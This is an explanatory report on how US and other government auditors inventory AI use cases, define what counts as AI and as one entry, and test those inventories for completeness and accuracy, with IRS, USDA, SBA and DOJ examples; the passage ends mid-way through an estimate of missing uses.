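# How government auditors inventory and assess AI systems, and what their methods miss

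## Government auditors and the duty to list AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose which organizations to audit for tax, flag suspect loans, analyze drone photographs and answer questions from the public. Many of them keep lists of these uses. Public auditors, who have long checked how governments spend money and run programs, now also check these lists and how agencies manage the systems on them. In the United States, such a list is called an AI inventory, and each entry is an AI use case, meaning one application of AI to one agency need. Fifty-six federal agencies reported 3,611 use cases for 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

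### The auditors and what they can do

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies and reports to Congress, often because a committee or member requested the work. An inspector general is the independent auditor and investigator inside a single agency, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Most other countries have a national audit office, which the profession calls a supreme audit institution. It audits the government as a whole, as GAO does, and normally reports to parliament.

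Government auditors all need independence and access to records, but none of them runs the agencies it audits. They usually act by making recommendations, which an agency can accept, dispute or ignore. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of AI at 23 civilian agencies, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten of the 19 agreed with theirs. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy did not agree that it should tell agencies which of them had to comply with a memorandum on regulating AI. By July 2024 it had not reported any action to GAO, which could only leave the recommendation open.

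Agencies that accept a recommendation do not always carry it out fully. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to complete its AI inventory and submitted its 2023 list as proof, but GAO checked the list and still found gaps. The action that satisfied a recommendation can also be reversed after GAO closes it. In July 2024, GAO closed a recommendation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies what to put in their inventories, because an October 2023 executive order had done what GAO asked. The government rescinded that order in January 2025.

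Inspectors general work under the same limit. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a dispute at the Small Business Administration (SBA) over a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general believed it was high-impact, OMB's term for uses with significant effects on rights or safety. SBA managers disagreed, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which concern boards, strategies, policies and processes. As Bracken describes them, none would reclassify the pilot, so that decision stayed with the agency. Congress has stronger tools. In May 2026, the month in which GAO criticized the SBA's reporting, a House committee advanced a bill to make the agency report on its AI use every year.

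### How an auditor builds a finding

A full audit finding has four parts. The criterion is the law, rule or good practice the auditor judges against. The condition is what the auditor found. The cause is why the condition differs from the criterion, and the effect is the harm that follows or could follow.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a May 2026 report by the inspector general of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), gives a short example. The criterion was a departmental regulation requiring every IT system to have an authorization to operate, a senior official's formal decision that the system is secure enough to run. The condition was that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI use cases had gone into service without one. The inspector general identified the cause as a rollout that put AI adoption ahead of security and governance controls. The effect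 was that managers had no assurance that controls were in place, which left the department open to data breaches and damage to its reputation.

The evidence for these parts varies in strength. Anyone with the department's records can repeat the count of 73. The effect is only a possible one, because USDA OIG tied no actual breach to the missing authorizations, and a system without the paperwork may still be secure. The cause matters mainly because the remedy has to address it. The inspector general recommended that USDA complete a risk assessment and decide on authorization before putting any AI on its network. USDA agreed and set a deadline of December 31, 2026.

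Each part must be supported by "sufficient, appropriate evidence," a phrase from GAO's rulebook for government audits, the Yellow Book, whose current edition is *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024). Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable outsider, and appropriate if it bears on the question and the auditor can rely on it. A manager's assurance that a list is complete bears on the question, but it is weak support if nothing else backs it up. An auditor who relies on too little evidence runs what *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, a chapter of the 2007 edition, calls audit risk, the possibility that the findings or conclusions are wrong or incomplete. The same risk arises when someone deliberately misleads the auditor. The evidence doesn't have to prove the conclusions, but it must provide a reasonable basis for them.

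The amount of evidence to expect depends on the kind of work. A performance audit assesses how well a program or agency is doing and follows the Yellow Book. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO audited the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from April 2024 to March 2026. It analyzed the agency's 2022 to 2025 inventories, checked whether staff had filled in the required fields and whether the dates agreed, read policies and other documents, and interviewed officials. GAO made eight recommendations, and the IRS agreed with all of them.

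An inspection is usually narrower, and inspectors general conduct it under separate, more flexible standards. The USDA report is an inspection, and the work was done remotely. To see whether the department had checked its AI for high impact, the inspectors requested documents on eight use cases, which they chose by judgment because the descriptions suggested high stakes. The department had not performed or documented the required reviews for those eight. This finding can't be statistically generalized to the other 74 use cases, but the count of missing authorizations covers all 82.

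In a technology assessment, GAO explains to Congress what a technology can do, what risks it carries and which policies lawmakers might consider. GAO does not measure an agency against a criterion in these assessments, so they contain no four-part findings, and they normally end with policy options instead of recommendations.

### Why the list comes first

The inspectors at USDA drew their eight cases from the department's own inventory, so they could not have selected a use case missing from it, however important. GAO found that work began at the IRS in November 2022 on a system that looks for possible insider threats among users of the agency's computers, but the system did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. An auditor working from the inventory would have missed it for two and a half years. Auditors do sometimes find unlisted systems, as the SBA's inspector general did with the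 fraud pilot and GAO did with several tools that the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases. But somebody first has to suspect that a system is missing from the list, and unlisted systems are rarely examined.

### The duty to keep an inventory

In the United States, the duty to list AI began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020. Section 5 (Federal Register, 2020) gave the council of federal chief information officers 60 days to set the format for the lists. Agencies then had 180 days to list their current and planned uses of AI, and had to do so again every year. They were to share the lists with one another and, as far as practicable, publish them. The order did not cover defense and national security systems, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, or research and development.

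After listing their AI, agencies also had to compare the systems they already operated with the order's principles, which included accuracy, security and regular monitoring. Within 120 days, they had to plan to fix or retire any that fell short. Three years later, GAO was still recommending that the departments of Commerce, Education, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services and the Interior, among others, draw up such plans.

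Congress put the inventory into law with the Advancing American AI Act of December 23, 2022. Section 7225 requires OMB's director to have each agency prepare, maintain, share and publish an inventory of its AI. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The requirement had to begin within 60 days of enactment and runs for five years, so it expires by late February 2028 unless Congress extends it. If it expires, the duty would rest on executive orders and OMB policy, which a president can change without Congress.

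That difference mattered in January 2025, when Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was revoked but the act remained in force. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) had cited both as sources of the duty.

The present rules date from April 3, 2025, when OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known by its number, M-25-21. OMB, unlike an auditor, can give agencies instructions, and the memorandum requires them to inventory their AI use cases at least once a year, send the result to OMB and post a public version. The Department of Defense and the intelligence community are again exempt from this requirement. The memorandum also sets deadlines, counted from its date of issue, that auditors can use as ready-made criteria, as USDA OIG did with most of them.

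| Deadline | What agencies had to do under M-25-21 | USDA, according to its inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 (60 days) | Name a chief AI officer | Met |
| July 2, 2025 (90 days) | Convene an AI governance board (large agencies only) | Not among the items reviewed |
| September 30, 2025 (180 days) | Publish a compliance plan and, at large agencies, an AI strategy | Met |
| December 29, 2025 (270 days) | Update IT, data, security and privacy policies; write a policy on generative AI | Not met |
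| April 3, 2026 (365 days) | Apply minimum risk practices to high-impact AI, or stop using it | Not met |
| Every year | Submit and publish the inventory | Met |

USDA met the early deadlines but missed the later ones. The SBA was further behind. According to Bracken, its inspector general found in September 2026 that the agency had not yet convened its governance board, finished its strategy or written a generative AI policy.

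M-25-21 leaves the details of each year's inventory to separate instructions. According to FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, internal guidance in June 2025 gave agencies deadlines of November 4 for submission to OMB and December 2 for publication, but the November date fell during a government shutdown. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) moved the deadlines to December 22, 2025 for submission and January 28, 2026 for publication. Agencies also had until April 3, 2026 to publish a summary of every waiver, meaning a chief AI officer's written decision to excuse a use from one or more of the minimum risk practices. The SBA published its first inventory in March.

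No instructions for the 2026 inventory had become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that agencies have none, since the 2025 deadlines circulated inside the government months before the lists came out. The annual duty under M-25-21 applies either way. OMB issued a newer AI memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025, but it complements the rules on buying AI and deals with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

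### The internal inventory and the published one

An agency's internal AI inventory is longer than its public one, sometimes much longer. In December 2024, the IRS had 107 use cases in its internal inventory, but fewer than half of them, 49, were in the public list that the Treasury Department publishes for it. GAO found that the internal inventory had grown to 126 use cases by June 2025, and that the IRS had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as research that it did not have to report.

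The rules allow for much of this gap, and they have changed. Executive Order 13960 asked only for "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses, so agencies did not have to inventory sensitive ones. Under the 2025 instructions, an agency must report a sensitive use to OMB but may withhold it from the public version on grounds such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. It may not leave out a system because the system is not public-facing or to avoid embarrassment.

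The list that goes to OMB and the public list both exclude national security systems, AI used by the intelligence community, and most basic and applied research. Agencies must now list everyday commercial AI, but only in outline. For 20 common purposes, such as drafting documents, writing code or summarizing meetings, an agency can report a use once for all its offices if it is not high-impact.

GAO worked from the internal inventory at the IRS and could ask officials about entries that no outsider would have known of. Researchers and journalists have only the published list, so they cannot tell whether an agency lawfully omitted a use or forgot to list it. The waiver rules give them limited information about omitted uses. When an agency waives a risk practice for a use that it keeps off the public list, it must still publish how many such uses there are and how many requirements it waived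 for each.

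## What counts as an AI system, and what counts as one entry

Anyone who compiles an AI inventory has to decide which software counts as AI and how much of it belongs in one entry. Changing either decision can add or remove entries even if an agency hasn't installed or retired any software, so the total of 3,611 use cases that federal agencies reported for 2025 depends partly on definitions.

### The definitions

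US civilian agencies use a definition that Congress wrote into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It has five parts, which OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) reproduces in full. A system needs to fit only one of them:

- It copes with varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or it learns from experience and improves as it gets more data.
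- It solves tasks that take human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
- Its designers meant it to think or act like a human, as with neural networks.
- It is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task.
- Its designers meant it to act rationally, as with a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to reach goals.

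This definition is very broad. Read literally, it includes a 1970s chess program whose programmers wrote every rule, because chess takes planning. OMB therefore added notes on how to read the definition, and Vought repeated them in M-25-21. The notes exclude robotic process automation (software that repeats a clerk's routine steps) and any other system whose behavior comes only from rules that people defined. A system that combines written rules with even one learned component still counts as AI.

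Other notes widen the definition. Agencies cannot exclude a system as too simple because it has few parameters, uses a basic type of model or was trained on little data. Human oversight doesn't affect whether a system counts either, although the statute's first part mentions a lack of oversight.

The Defense Department has its own definition of AI, according to an October 2026 GAO review. It defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns, drawing conclusions or making predictions. This definition does not exclude systems that follow human-written rules. What people think normally requires human intelligence also changes over time. For example, planning a driving route once took a person with a map. Defense officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026, but adding that figure to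 the civilian total would mix two definitions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 define an AI system in nearly identical terms, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to. Inference is the deciding criterion in both definitions, and the act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

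The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national audit office, audits algorithms, a wider category than AI systems. It defines an algorithm as any set of rules and instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem or answer a question, including even automated mass mailings. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues report in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that lawyers, administrators, IT staff and data scientists could still understand the term differently. The audit office held brainstorming sessions with outside professionals to agree on terms before it could define what it was auditing.

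The definitions differ most over simple statistics and fixed rules:

| Definition | Deciding words | Regression model | Score based on fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 US act, with OMB's notes | Learns from data; not "only" human-defined rules | In | Out |
| US Defense Department | Tasks that normally require human intelligence | Probably in, since prediction is an example | Arguable |
| OECD and EU AI Act | Infers how to produce outputs | In on a plain reading, but EU guidelines leave some out | Out of the EU act if people wrote all the rules |
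| Netherlands Court of Audit | Rules and instructions that a computer follows | In | In |

### Hard cases

A regression model predicts a number by adding up several factors, each multiplied by a weight that a computer estimates from past cases. One of the entries in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Agency Inventory of Use Cases* (2023) is a model of this kind. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, wanted to predict how many days an item would take to arrive after the approval of a purchase order. The model has the form

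days = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's describe the request, the vendor and the item, and the b's are the weights that best fit past orders. No person sets the weights, so the exclusion for human-defined rules doesn't apply. The bureau can also estimate them again as new orders come in, which arguably makes this a system that learns from experience. Yet statisticians were fitting such equations long before computers existed, and many offices would not think of them as AI.

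GAO reported in its review of the IRS that US agencies had to include all regression models in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024. However, OMB dropped only the explicit instruction. It kept its note that agencies should not call a system too simple because of the type of model it uses, and it told them to include a use when in doubt. One careful agency could therefore have removed its regressions in 2024 while another kept them, so any comparison of the two years' totals has to allow for this.

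The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory had two cybersecurity entries, but only one was AI. Officials told GAO for a review published in February 2024 that the department had wrongly labeled the other, a tool for scoring cyber threats, as AI. The department reviewed proposed entries but did not check whether they were AI.

A reviewer could not have determined from the tool's purpose whether it counted as AI. A threat score can come from a model that learned from past attacks or from a formula that analysts wrote, and only someone who knows how the tool works can tell which. The department's October 2024 guidance addresses this by requiring an inventory manager in each part of the department to consult people with technical knowledge of a use case before deciding whether to list it.

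The same difficulty is more serious when the score affects people. Suppose a benefits office gives a claim three points for a recently opened bank account and two for an address that appears on another claim, and stops payment at five. If staff chose the points from experience, OMB's notes exclude the system. If a regression produced the same points from old fraud cases, the system is AI even if the office never updates them, because OMB's legal definition of an AI system includes "static" as well as "dynamic" machine learning. Both versions stop payment to the same people, some of them innocent, but only the regression version belongs in the inventory.

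Purchased services raise a different problem, because an agency may not know that they use AI. The company ID.me verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials told GAO that they had not known the company used AI. OMB requires agencies to list AI that others develop or buy for them, so GAO concluded that the company's AI belonged in the inventory. The IRS agreed and began adding entries for two uses.

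The limit of this rule is harder to find. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), its memorandum on buying AI, excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally and that the contract doesn't require. A consultant who polishes a report with a chatbot clearly falls within that exception. A contract for identity verification may not mention AI either, since IRS procurement officials say that contracts tend to describe the result rather than the technology. But in that case the AI's output is part of what the IRS is paying for, and a taxpayer who wrongly fails the check may be unable to get into an IRS account.

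A general chatbot is plainly AI under all the definitions, but it is less clear what an agency should list when a staff member uses one. Like the 2020 executive order, the Advancing American AI Act leaves out common commercial products, and its only examples are word processors and map navigation. *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a recommendation on the government website ai.gov, objected that the inventory guidance at the time defined this exception only by those two examples. OMB later supplied a test for the rules on buying AI, under which a product qualifies only if it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects spelling meets both conditions, but a chatbot fails the second because AI is its main purpose.

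For inventories, the purpose of each use now matters more than the product. Asking a chatbot for the first draft of a letter is one of the 20 common tasks that an agency can report once for all staff. If a staff member also asks the chatbot whether to approve a loan and relies on the answer, that is a separate use and probably a high-impact one. Both uses involve the same software and account, and perhaps nobody else knows what the person asked. If the staff member uses a private account without the IT department's knowledge, a practice called shadow AI, the agency may have no record of the use.

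### Technique or effect

People who would define AI by how it works disagree about these cases with those who would list automated systems by what they do to people. When OMB drafted its earlier AI rules in 2023, some commenters asked it to include automated decision-making systems in the definition. OMB declined, replying in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024) that such systems do not always rely on AI and that its rules would cover the ones that did. It also wanted to keep the definition in the AI in Government Act of 2020, the law that had directed it to write the rules.

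That legal reason explains OMB's choice better than it justifies a narrow definition in general, because Congress can change the statute and other countries can write their own. OMB itself may have had more discretion than its answer suggests, because in the same document it cited its long-standing authority to make binding policy on all federal information technology, which includes software with fixed rules.

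A stronger argument for the narrow definition is that if special rules for AI exist to deal with the weaknesses of software that learns from data, only that software needs them. It can reproduce biases in the data, it can get worse as conditions change, and its developers often can't explain a given output. People can read and correct a rule that somebody wrote. A narrow definition also keeps the list short enough to review. A list of every automated rule would include payroll formulas and mass mailings, leaving reviewers less time for the systems that matter.

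The claim that people can read fixed rules is only partly true. Thousands of rules can interact in ways nobody foresaw, while a regression with two weights is easy to check. Most of the controls in M-25-21 are also relevant to systems that don't learn. For high-impact AI, Vought requires practices including testing before deployment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a chance to appeal. A person whose benefits stop because of a badly chosen fixed rule needs an appeal just as much. The concern about workload is more persuasive, but it is a better reason to exclude unimportant systems than to exclude systems based on their technique. An agency could leave out mass mailings because they involve no decisions about anyone.

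The argument from effects is that the duty to list a system should depend on what the system does to people. Governments oversee automated decisions because mistakes can deprive people of money, services or liberty, and a wrong refusal does the same damage whether a computer or a clerk chose the weights. There is some evidence that auditors can work this way. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues used one audit framework to assess the risks of three Dutch government algorithms with a substantial impact on citizens, which ranged from decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition. The test was small, and the framework's own developers ran it, but it is evidence against the idea that simple systems need a separate kind of audit.

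However, effects are harder to establish than techniques. The Small Business Administration and its inspector general could not agree on whether a fraud pilot was high-impact, but an engineer on the project could have told them whether it learned from data. A system's effects may become clear only after it has been in use for some time, and by then it should already be in the inventory. A test based on decisions about people could also miss AI that harms them indirectly, such as a coding tool that introduces a security flaw.

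Current US rules favor the narrow definition. A system must be AI to enter the inventory, and it must also be high-impact to come under the strictest controls. The benefits office's fixed-rule score fails the test of technique, so nobody has to assess its effects. A government could instead list a system if it is AI *or* if it has significant effects on people, which would add the fixed-rule score and keep the coding tool. The list would be longer, and officials would still argue about which effects are significant, but it would be better for protecting people from bad automated decisions. The narrow definition is still better for measuring how fast agencies are adopting AI.

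### What one entry covers

Once an agency has identified its AI, it has to divide that AI into use cases. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI helps carry out an agency's mission, improves its decisions or gives the public a particular benefit. A model is the component that turns inputs into outputs using computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. A product is what a vendor sells, and it may contain several models, including ones made by other companies. An information system is the larger set of technology and data that an agency runs and secures as a unit, and it is what receives an authorization to operate.

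These units don't match one to one. A chatbot product may use several models, and one model may serve dozens of use cases. Under the IRS's definition, a single use case can include several models and datasets, as long as they meet a particular business need. M-25-21's requirements apply to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them.

Entries also vary greatly in size. The Department of Health and Human Services' 2024 inventory (HHS, 2024) had one entry for unlocking phones with facial recognition and another for planning travel routes with Google Maps and Apple Maps, which are made by competing companies. Each counted as one entry, as did a specialized Food and Drug Administration tool for classifying the roles of facilities in supply chains.

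GAO and the IRS disagreed in two cases about what should count as one inventory entry. In one case, a single entry covered a tool that originally helped select tax returns to audit for research. Two other business units had since begun using it to select returns to audit based on the risk of noncompliance. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because all three uses had a similar goal.

GAO wanted separate entries. Its 2021 accountability framework, a set of practices for judging how agencies manage AI, calls for agencies to consider whether extending a system beyond its original context is appropriate. The units dealt with different groups of taxpayers. With separate entries, the IRS could record when each use began, its risks and benefits in the new setting, and whether it was high-impact.

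The other disputed entry covered a tool that translated code between programming languages and a chatbot that answered programmers' questions about the code. The IRS's AI governance officials argued that programmers used both in the same scenario and that the definition of a use case allowed several models. GAO pointed out that the same definition refers to a specific business use. The staff responsible for the two tools had confirmed that each worked independently. GAO also relied on its framework's advice to evaluate a system by separating components with clearly different functions.

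GAO has the stronger argument about audit selection. A tool suitable for choosing research cases may be unfair or inaccurate when a unit uses it to find suspected noncompliance, and the unit has nowhere to record that difference if both uses share one entry. The IRS inventory also didn't consistently group uses by goal. It had separate entries for two tools that analyzed the same tax form to help find issues for audit.

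The coding tools are a closer case. OMB's definition refers to a scenario, and the programmers used both tools in one workflow. GAO's objection depends on how the tools function, so it defines an entry more by the software than by its use. There is still a practical reason to separate the tools, because one set of test results could not describe both. A tester would judge a translator by whether the new code does what the old code did, and a chatbot by whether its answers are correct.

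GAO's reasons suggest that an agency should split an entry when a required field needs two different answers, although GAO did not put it this way. The audit-selection uses could differ in starting date and high-impact status. The coding tools have different outputs, which OMB also requires agencies to describe. Under this rule, an agency would not need a new entry for every office that drafts letters with the same chatbot.

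Splitting entries creates more work, and the IRS team that maintains the inventory lost over three-quarters of its staff in 2025. Splitting also makes AI use appear to grow. The IRS had already split some earlier entries after deciding that they contained several use cases. But its instructions did not tell staff when to create more than one entry, and its checklist did not have them check that each entry described a single use case. GAO recommended more complete guidance but did not recommend that the IRS split either entry.

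### One model in five offices

An invented department shows what each way of counting leaves out. It pays for one general-purpose language model, and five of its offices use it:

| Office | Use of the model | Information system | How the department reports it under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | First drafts of announcements | Staff chat platform | Shared entry for a common purpose |
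| Policy | Summaries of long reports | Staff chat platform | Shared entry for a common purpose |
| Software | Writing code | Staff chat platform | Shared entry for a common purpose |
| Benefits | Recommending which claims to refuse | Claims system | Individual entry |
| Inspections | Ranking safety complaints | Complaints system | Individual entry |

The department has five use cases, three information systems and one model. If a vendor update causes the model to sometimes overlook the word "not" in long documents, the policy office may circulate a misleading summary, the benefits office may refuse a valid claim, and the inspections office may rank a dangerous site last.

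Someone with only the count of use cases would see five separate activities and no sign that they share a fault. The inventory itself would help little, because OMB asks for the vendor's name and the name of any system with an authorization to operate, but its 2025 inventory has no field for the model or its version. The vendor's name may not reveal the connection either, because if the benefits office bought its claims software from a specialist company, it would probably name that company and not the one that made the model.

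The shared model also raises the risk that all five offices fail together. Suppose each office has a one-in-ten chance of a serious error in a given year. If the offices used unrelated models that failed independently, the chance of all five failing in the same year would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If every such error came from a fault in the shared model that affected all five offices, the chance would be one in ten. In both cases, an average of half an office a year would have a serious error, so an auditor who assessed the entries one by one would miss the far greater chance of losing all five services together.

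If the department counted by model, it could trace the fault immediately, but a single entry would cover uses with very different stakes. The entry would not show that one office uses the model to recommend refusing benefits while another uses it to draft announcements. Good test results on summaries would also be weak evidence of how well the model handles claims.

Counting by information system is the most useful method for security. If someone sets the wrong access permissions on the chat platform, the department knows which three of the five offices have a problem. But if the personnel office starts using the same platform to screen job applicants, the number of systems stays at three, even though the department has a new use that is probably high-impact.

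The department could count its AI in more than one way by keeping one row for each use case and adding columns for the model, its version and the information system. After a bad update, staff could sort the list by model and warn every affected office. This would include offices with common uses only if the department kept internal rows for them. Staff would still depend on vendors to disclose which model a product contains and when it changes. The IRS did not know that ID.me's service used AI, so an agency would need to ask for this information in its contracts.

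## How an auditor tests whether a list is complete and accurate

The IRS inventory left out AI tools that help build criminal cases, while the Homeland Security inventory included a tool that wasn't AI. An audit step that finds one of these faults will usually miss the other, so an auditor needs to separate four properties of a list:

| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does each entry describe a real AI use that belongs on the list? | An entry for a pilot that never began |
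| Completeness | Does every use that belongs on the list have an entry? | No entry for a model that screens benefit claims |
| Accuracy | Is what each field says true? | A wrong start date |
| Currency | Is it still true today? | A tool marked as active a year after staff switched it off |

Auditors do not always use "complete" and "accurate" in the same way. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide for its own auditors, defines accuracy as the extent to which data reflect the actual underlying information. Its definition of completeness covers both missing records and empty fields. But a list can have no empty fields and still lack most of its records, as when an agency with 100 AI uses lists only ten and fills in every field for those. It is clearer to use "completeness" only for missing records.

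A list can also be accurate when staff write it and wrong a few months later. In January 2025, a team under the IRS's chief technology officer supported 11 AI use cases. By May, the team had lost half its staff and the officer had paused or suspended support for ten of the 11, so an inventory that was correct in January would have needed ten corrections. Some errors aren't caused by age. In fall 2024, GAO found wrong deployment dates in the IRS inventory, which the agency was using to schedule reviews before an OMB deadline. The date fields were filled in, so a check for blanks would have missed the errors.

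Completeness and accuracy need separate tests because a sample drawn from a list can't reveal what the list omits. When GAO examined the spending data that federal agencies submitted for the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2018, it found that the data omitted awards for 39 financial assistance programs. To measure accuracy, it compared a representative government-wide sample of the submitted records with agencies' source records and other authoritative sources.

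### The two directions of testing

To test whether listed systems exist and are described accurately, an auditor can start with an entry and look for the system. The auditor may find that it was never built, isn't AI or doesn't do what the entry says. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with evidence of a system in use and look for its entry. GAO's guide describes the same two directions for any database. Auditors trace records back to source documents if they suspect some are ineligible or incorrect, and trace source documents to the database if they suspect records are missing.

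Company auditors face the same problem when a business leaves sales out of its accounts. *AS 2315*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of US public companies, warns that sampling recorded items cannot detect omitted ones. It suggests sampling shipping documents instead. If goods were shipped but the accounts show no sale, the auditor has found an omission. An auditor of an AI inventory similarly needs evidence that a system leaves whether or not anyone lists it.

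The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026) shows the limits of working only from the list. It covers IT systems in general, not AI specifically, but the method would be the same. The auditors compared inventory records with supporting documents. Of the 21 operational systems whose records they checked in full, only one had a record that met every requirement, although many of the faults were minor. All 21 came from the inventory, so this test could not have found an unlisted system.

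The department had found unlisted systems three years earlier. In February 2023, a ransomware attack hit a US Marshals Service system that had bypassed the agency's IT governance for over a decade. The Deputy Attorney General then ordered the head of each part of the department to certify that part's inventory, and ten parts turned out to have systems they had never recorded. An official told the inspector general that the certification was a one-time exercise.

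For the department's quarterly check, the chief information officer's staff extract a list of systems from the inventory and send it to the offices that run them. The check covers only systems that fall under federal security reporting rules, which leaves out 64% of the inventory. Extending it to the rest would improve accuracy but would not necessarily reveal unrecorded systems, because the list sent to offices would still include only systems already in the inventory.

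The same limit applies to a Marshals Service practice that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended as a possible model. Each month, security officers and system owners complete a 17-task checklist for their assigned systems, which includes verifying the inventory record. This should keep entries accurate and current, but an unrecorded system may have no assigned officer to report it. The 2023 certification was a better test of completeness, although it relied on each office to search its own operations honestly.

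Checking whether fields are filled in cannot show that a list is complete or accurate, because the auditor never looks beyond the list. It does find poor records with little effort, as does looking for duplicates or inconsistent dates, which GAO also did at the IRS. A closing date earlier than the opening date means at least one is wrong, but two plausible dates can both be false. At the Justice Department, most records stated whether a system had a special status such as critical infrastructure, but the inspector general could not verify these statements because no policy required offices to document their reasons.

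Strict rules about empty fields could make a list less complete. The IRS's AI governance officials accepted entries that gave only a name, a contact and a business unit, because they preferred a partial entry to none. GAO suggested requiring staff to complete key fields when they first submit an entry. That would improve the records, but the officials' concern is reasonable because an auditor can follow up on a partial entry but not a missing one. The IRS could accept short entries and mark them as unfinished, but someone would have to return to them, and the agency had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 because it lacked the staff.

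### Where to look for missing uses

Contracts are an obvious place to look for AI systems missing from a list. About 80% of the use cases in the IRS's June 2025 inventory involved contracting in some way. Even a complete search of contracts would have missed the other 25, which the agency developed itself.

As of May 2025, IRS procurement officials had not reviewed existing contracts for AI, and thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. The officials told GAO that a keyword search had limits because a contract may never mention "AI" or describe the technology. For example, a contract to "confirm applicants' identities from photographs" might lead to the use of facial recognition without containing any of the search terms. The search could also return contracts that involve no AI use, such as one for a conference about AI.

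An official who had pilot-tested keyword searches nevertheless thought they were feasible, partly because the agency's technical capabilities had improved. The staff had used search terms from OMB's guidance. They had not asked the AI governance team to suggest more terms or help pick out the results most likely to involve AI, and GAO thought both steps would make the searches more useful. GAO also pointed out that the IRS had contract management software, listed in the AI inventory, that could use AI to search the full text of contracts. It recommended that the IRS identify all its existing contracts involving AI.

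Better search terms would find contracts that describe AI in other words, but not those that give no indication of it. Someone has to ask the vendor about those. OMB now tells agencies to require vendors to disclose their use of AI when appropriate, which should help more with new contracts than with old ones.

A search also depends on the agency having the files. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury inspector general that oversees the IRS, examined seven IT contracts and found that none of the files had the final pre-award documents needed to show the contract's full history. The seven were hand-picked, so the result does not show how common the problem is. According to Accounting Today's *TIGTA*, the IRS also did not manage its cloud contracts centrally and could not provide an accurate inventory of its cloud applications.

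Security authorizations are another possible source, but an office that skips the inventory may also skip the authorization. Most of the Agriculture Department's operational AI uses went into service without an authorization, so an auditor who searched only authorizations could have missed them. Authorizations may also omit a new AI use on an already approved platform.

Network logs could show which staff computers connect to known AI services, including unapproved ones. They would not show AI that a vendor runs on its own servers behind an ordinary web page, or a chatbot that an employee uses on their own phone and mobile connection. Logs also don't normally show what an employee asked a chatbot, so they are weak evidence of what it was used for. Security scans would not find systems missing from the inventory if they cover only known systems. The Justice Department's inspector general describes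 scanning as a way to manage risks for systems already in the inventory.

Interviews can reveal what people use and why, but the wording of the questions matters. IRS officials responsible for missing entries told GAO that they knew about the agency's AI governance process but didn't know it applied to their contracted tools. If an auditor had asked whether they had listed everything required, they could have sincerely said yes. It is safer to ask which tools they depend on and then find out how those tools work. Even then, officials may not know how a tool works, as with ID.me's identity service, or may have a reason to withhold information. The IRS's criminal investigators said they might have left tools out because listing them would have inappropriately revealed information to people outside law enforcement.

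Auditors can check an inventory against news reports, lawsuits and audits of other subjects, which may mention AI that an agency's staff don't know about or chose not to disclose. GAO drew on its own related work at the IRS, including a review of identity verification that had reported the ID.me uses missing from the inventory. Journalists are more likely to discover a system that wrongly accuses people of fraud than one that sorts maintenance requests, so news reports are better for finding controversial uses than for judging the whole list.

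Some uses may escape almost every search. If an analyst builds a small model on a platform that the agency has already approved, there may be no separate contract, new authorization or unusual network traffic. Perhaps only the analyst and a few colleagues know about it.

### Estimating how many uses are missing

An auditor who has two lists can estimate how many uses are on neither. Suppose an agency's inventory has 80 entries, and a contract search finds 50 AI uses, 30 of which are on the inventory. The auditor now knows of 20 uses missing from the inventory and 100 uses in total. There are probably more, because the search missed 50 of the uses on the inventory and presumably missed some that aren't on it.

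Let N be the true number of uses. Assume that the contract search is equally likely to find a use whether or not it is on the inventory. The share of the search results that are on the inventory should then be close to the share of all uses that are on it:

30 / 50 ≈ 80 / N

N ≈ 80 × 50 / 30 ≈ 133

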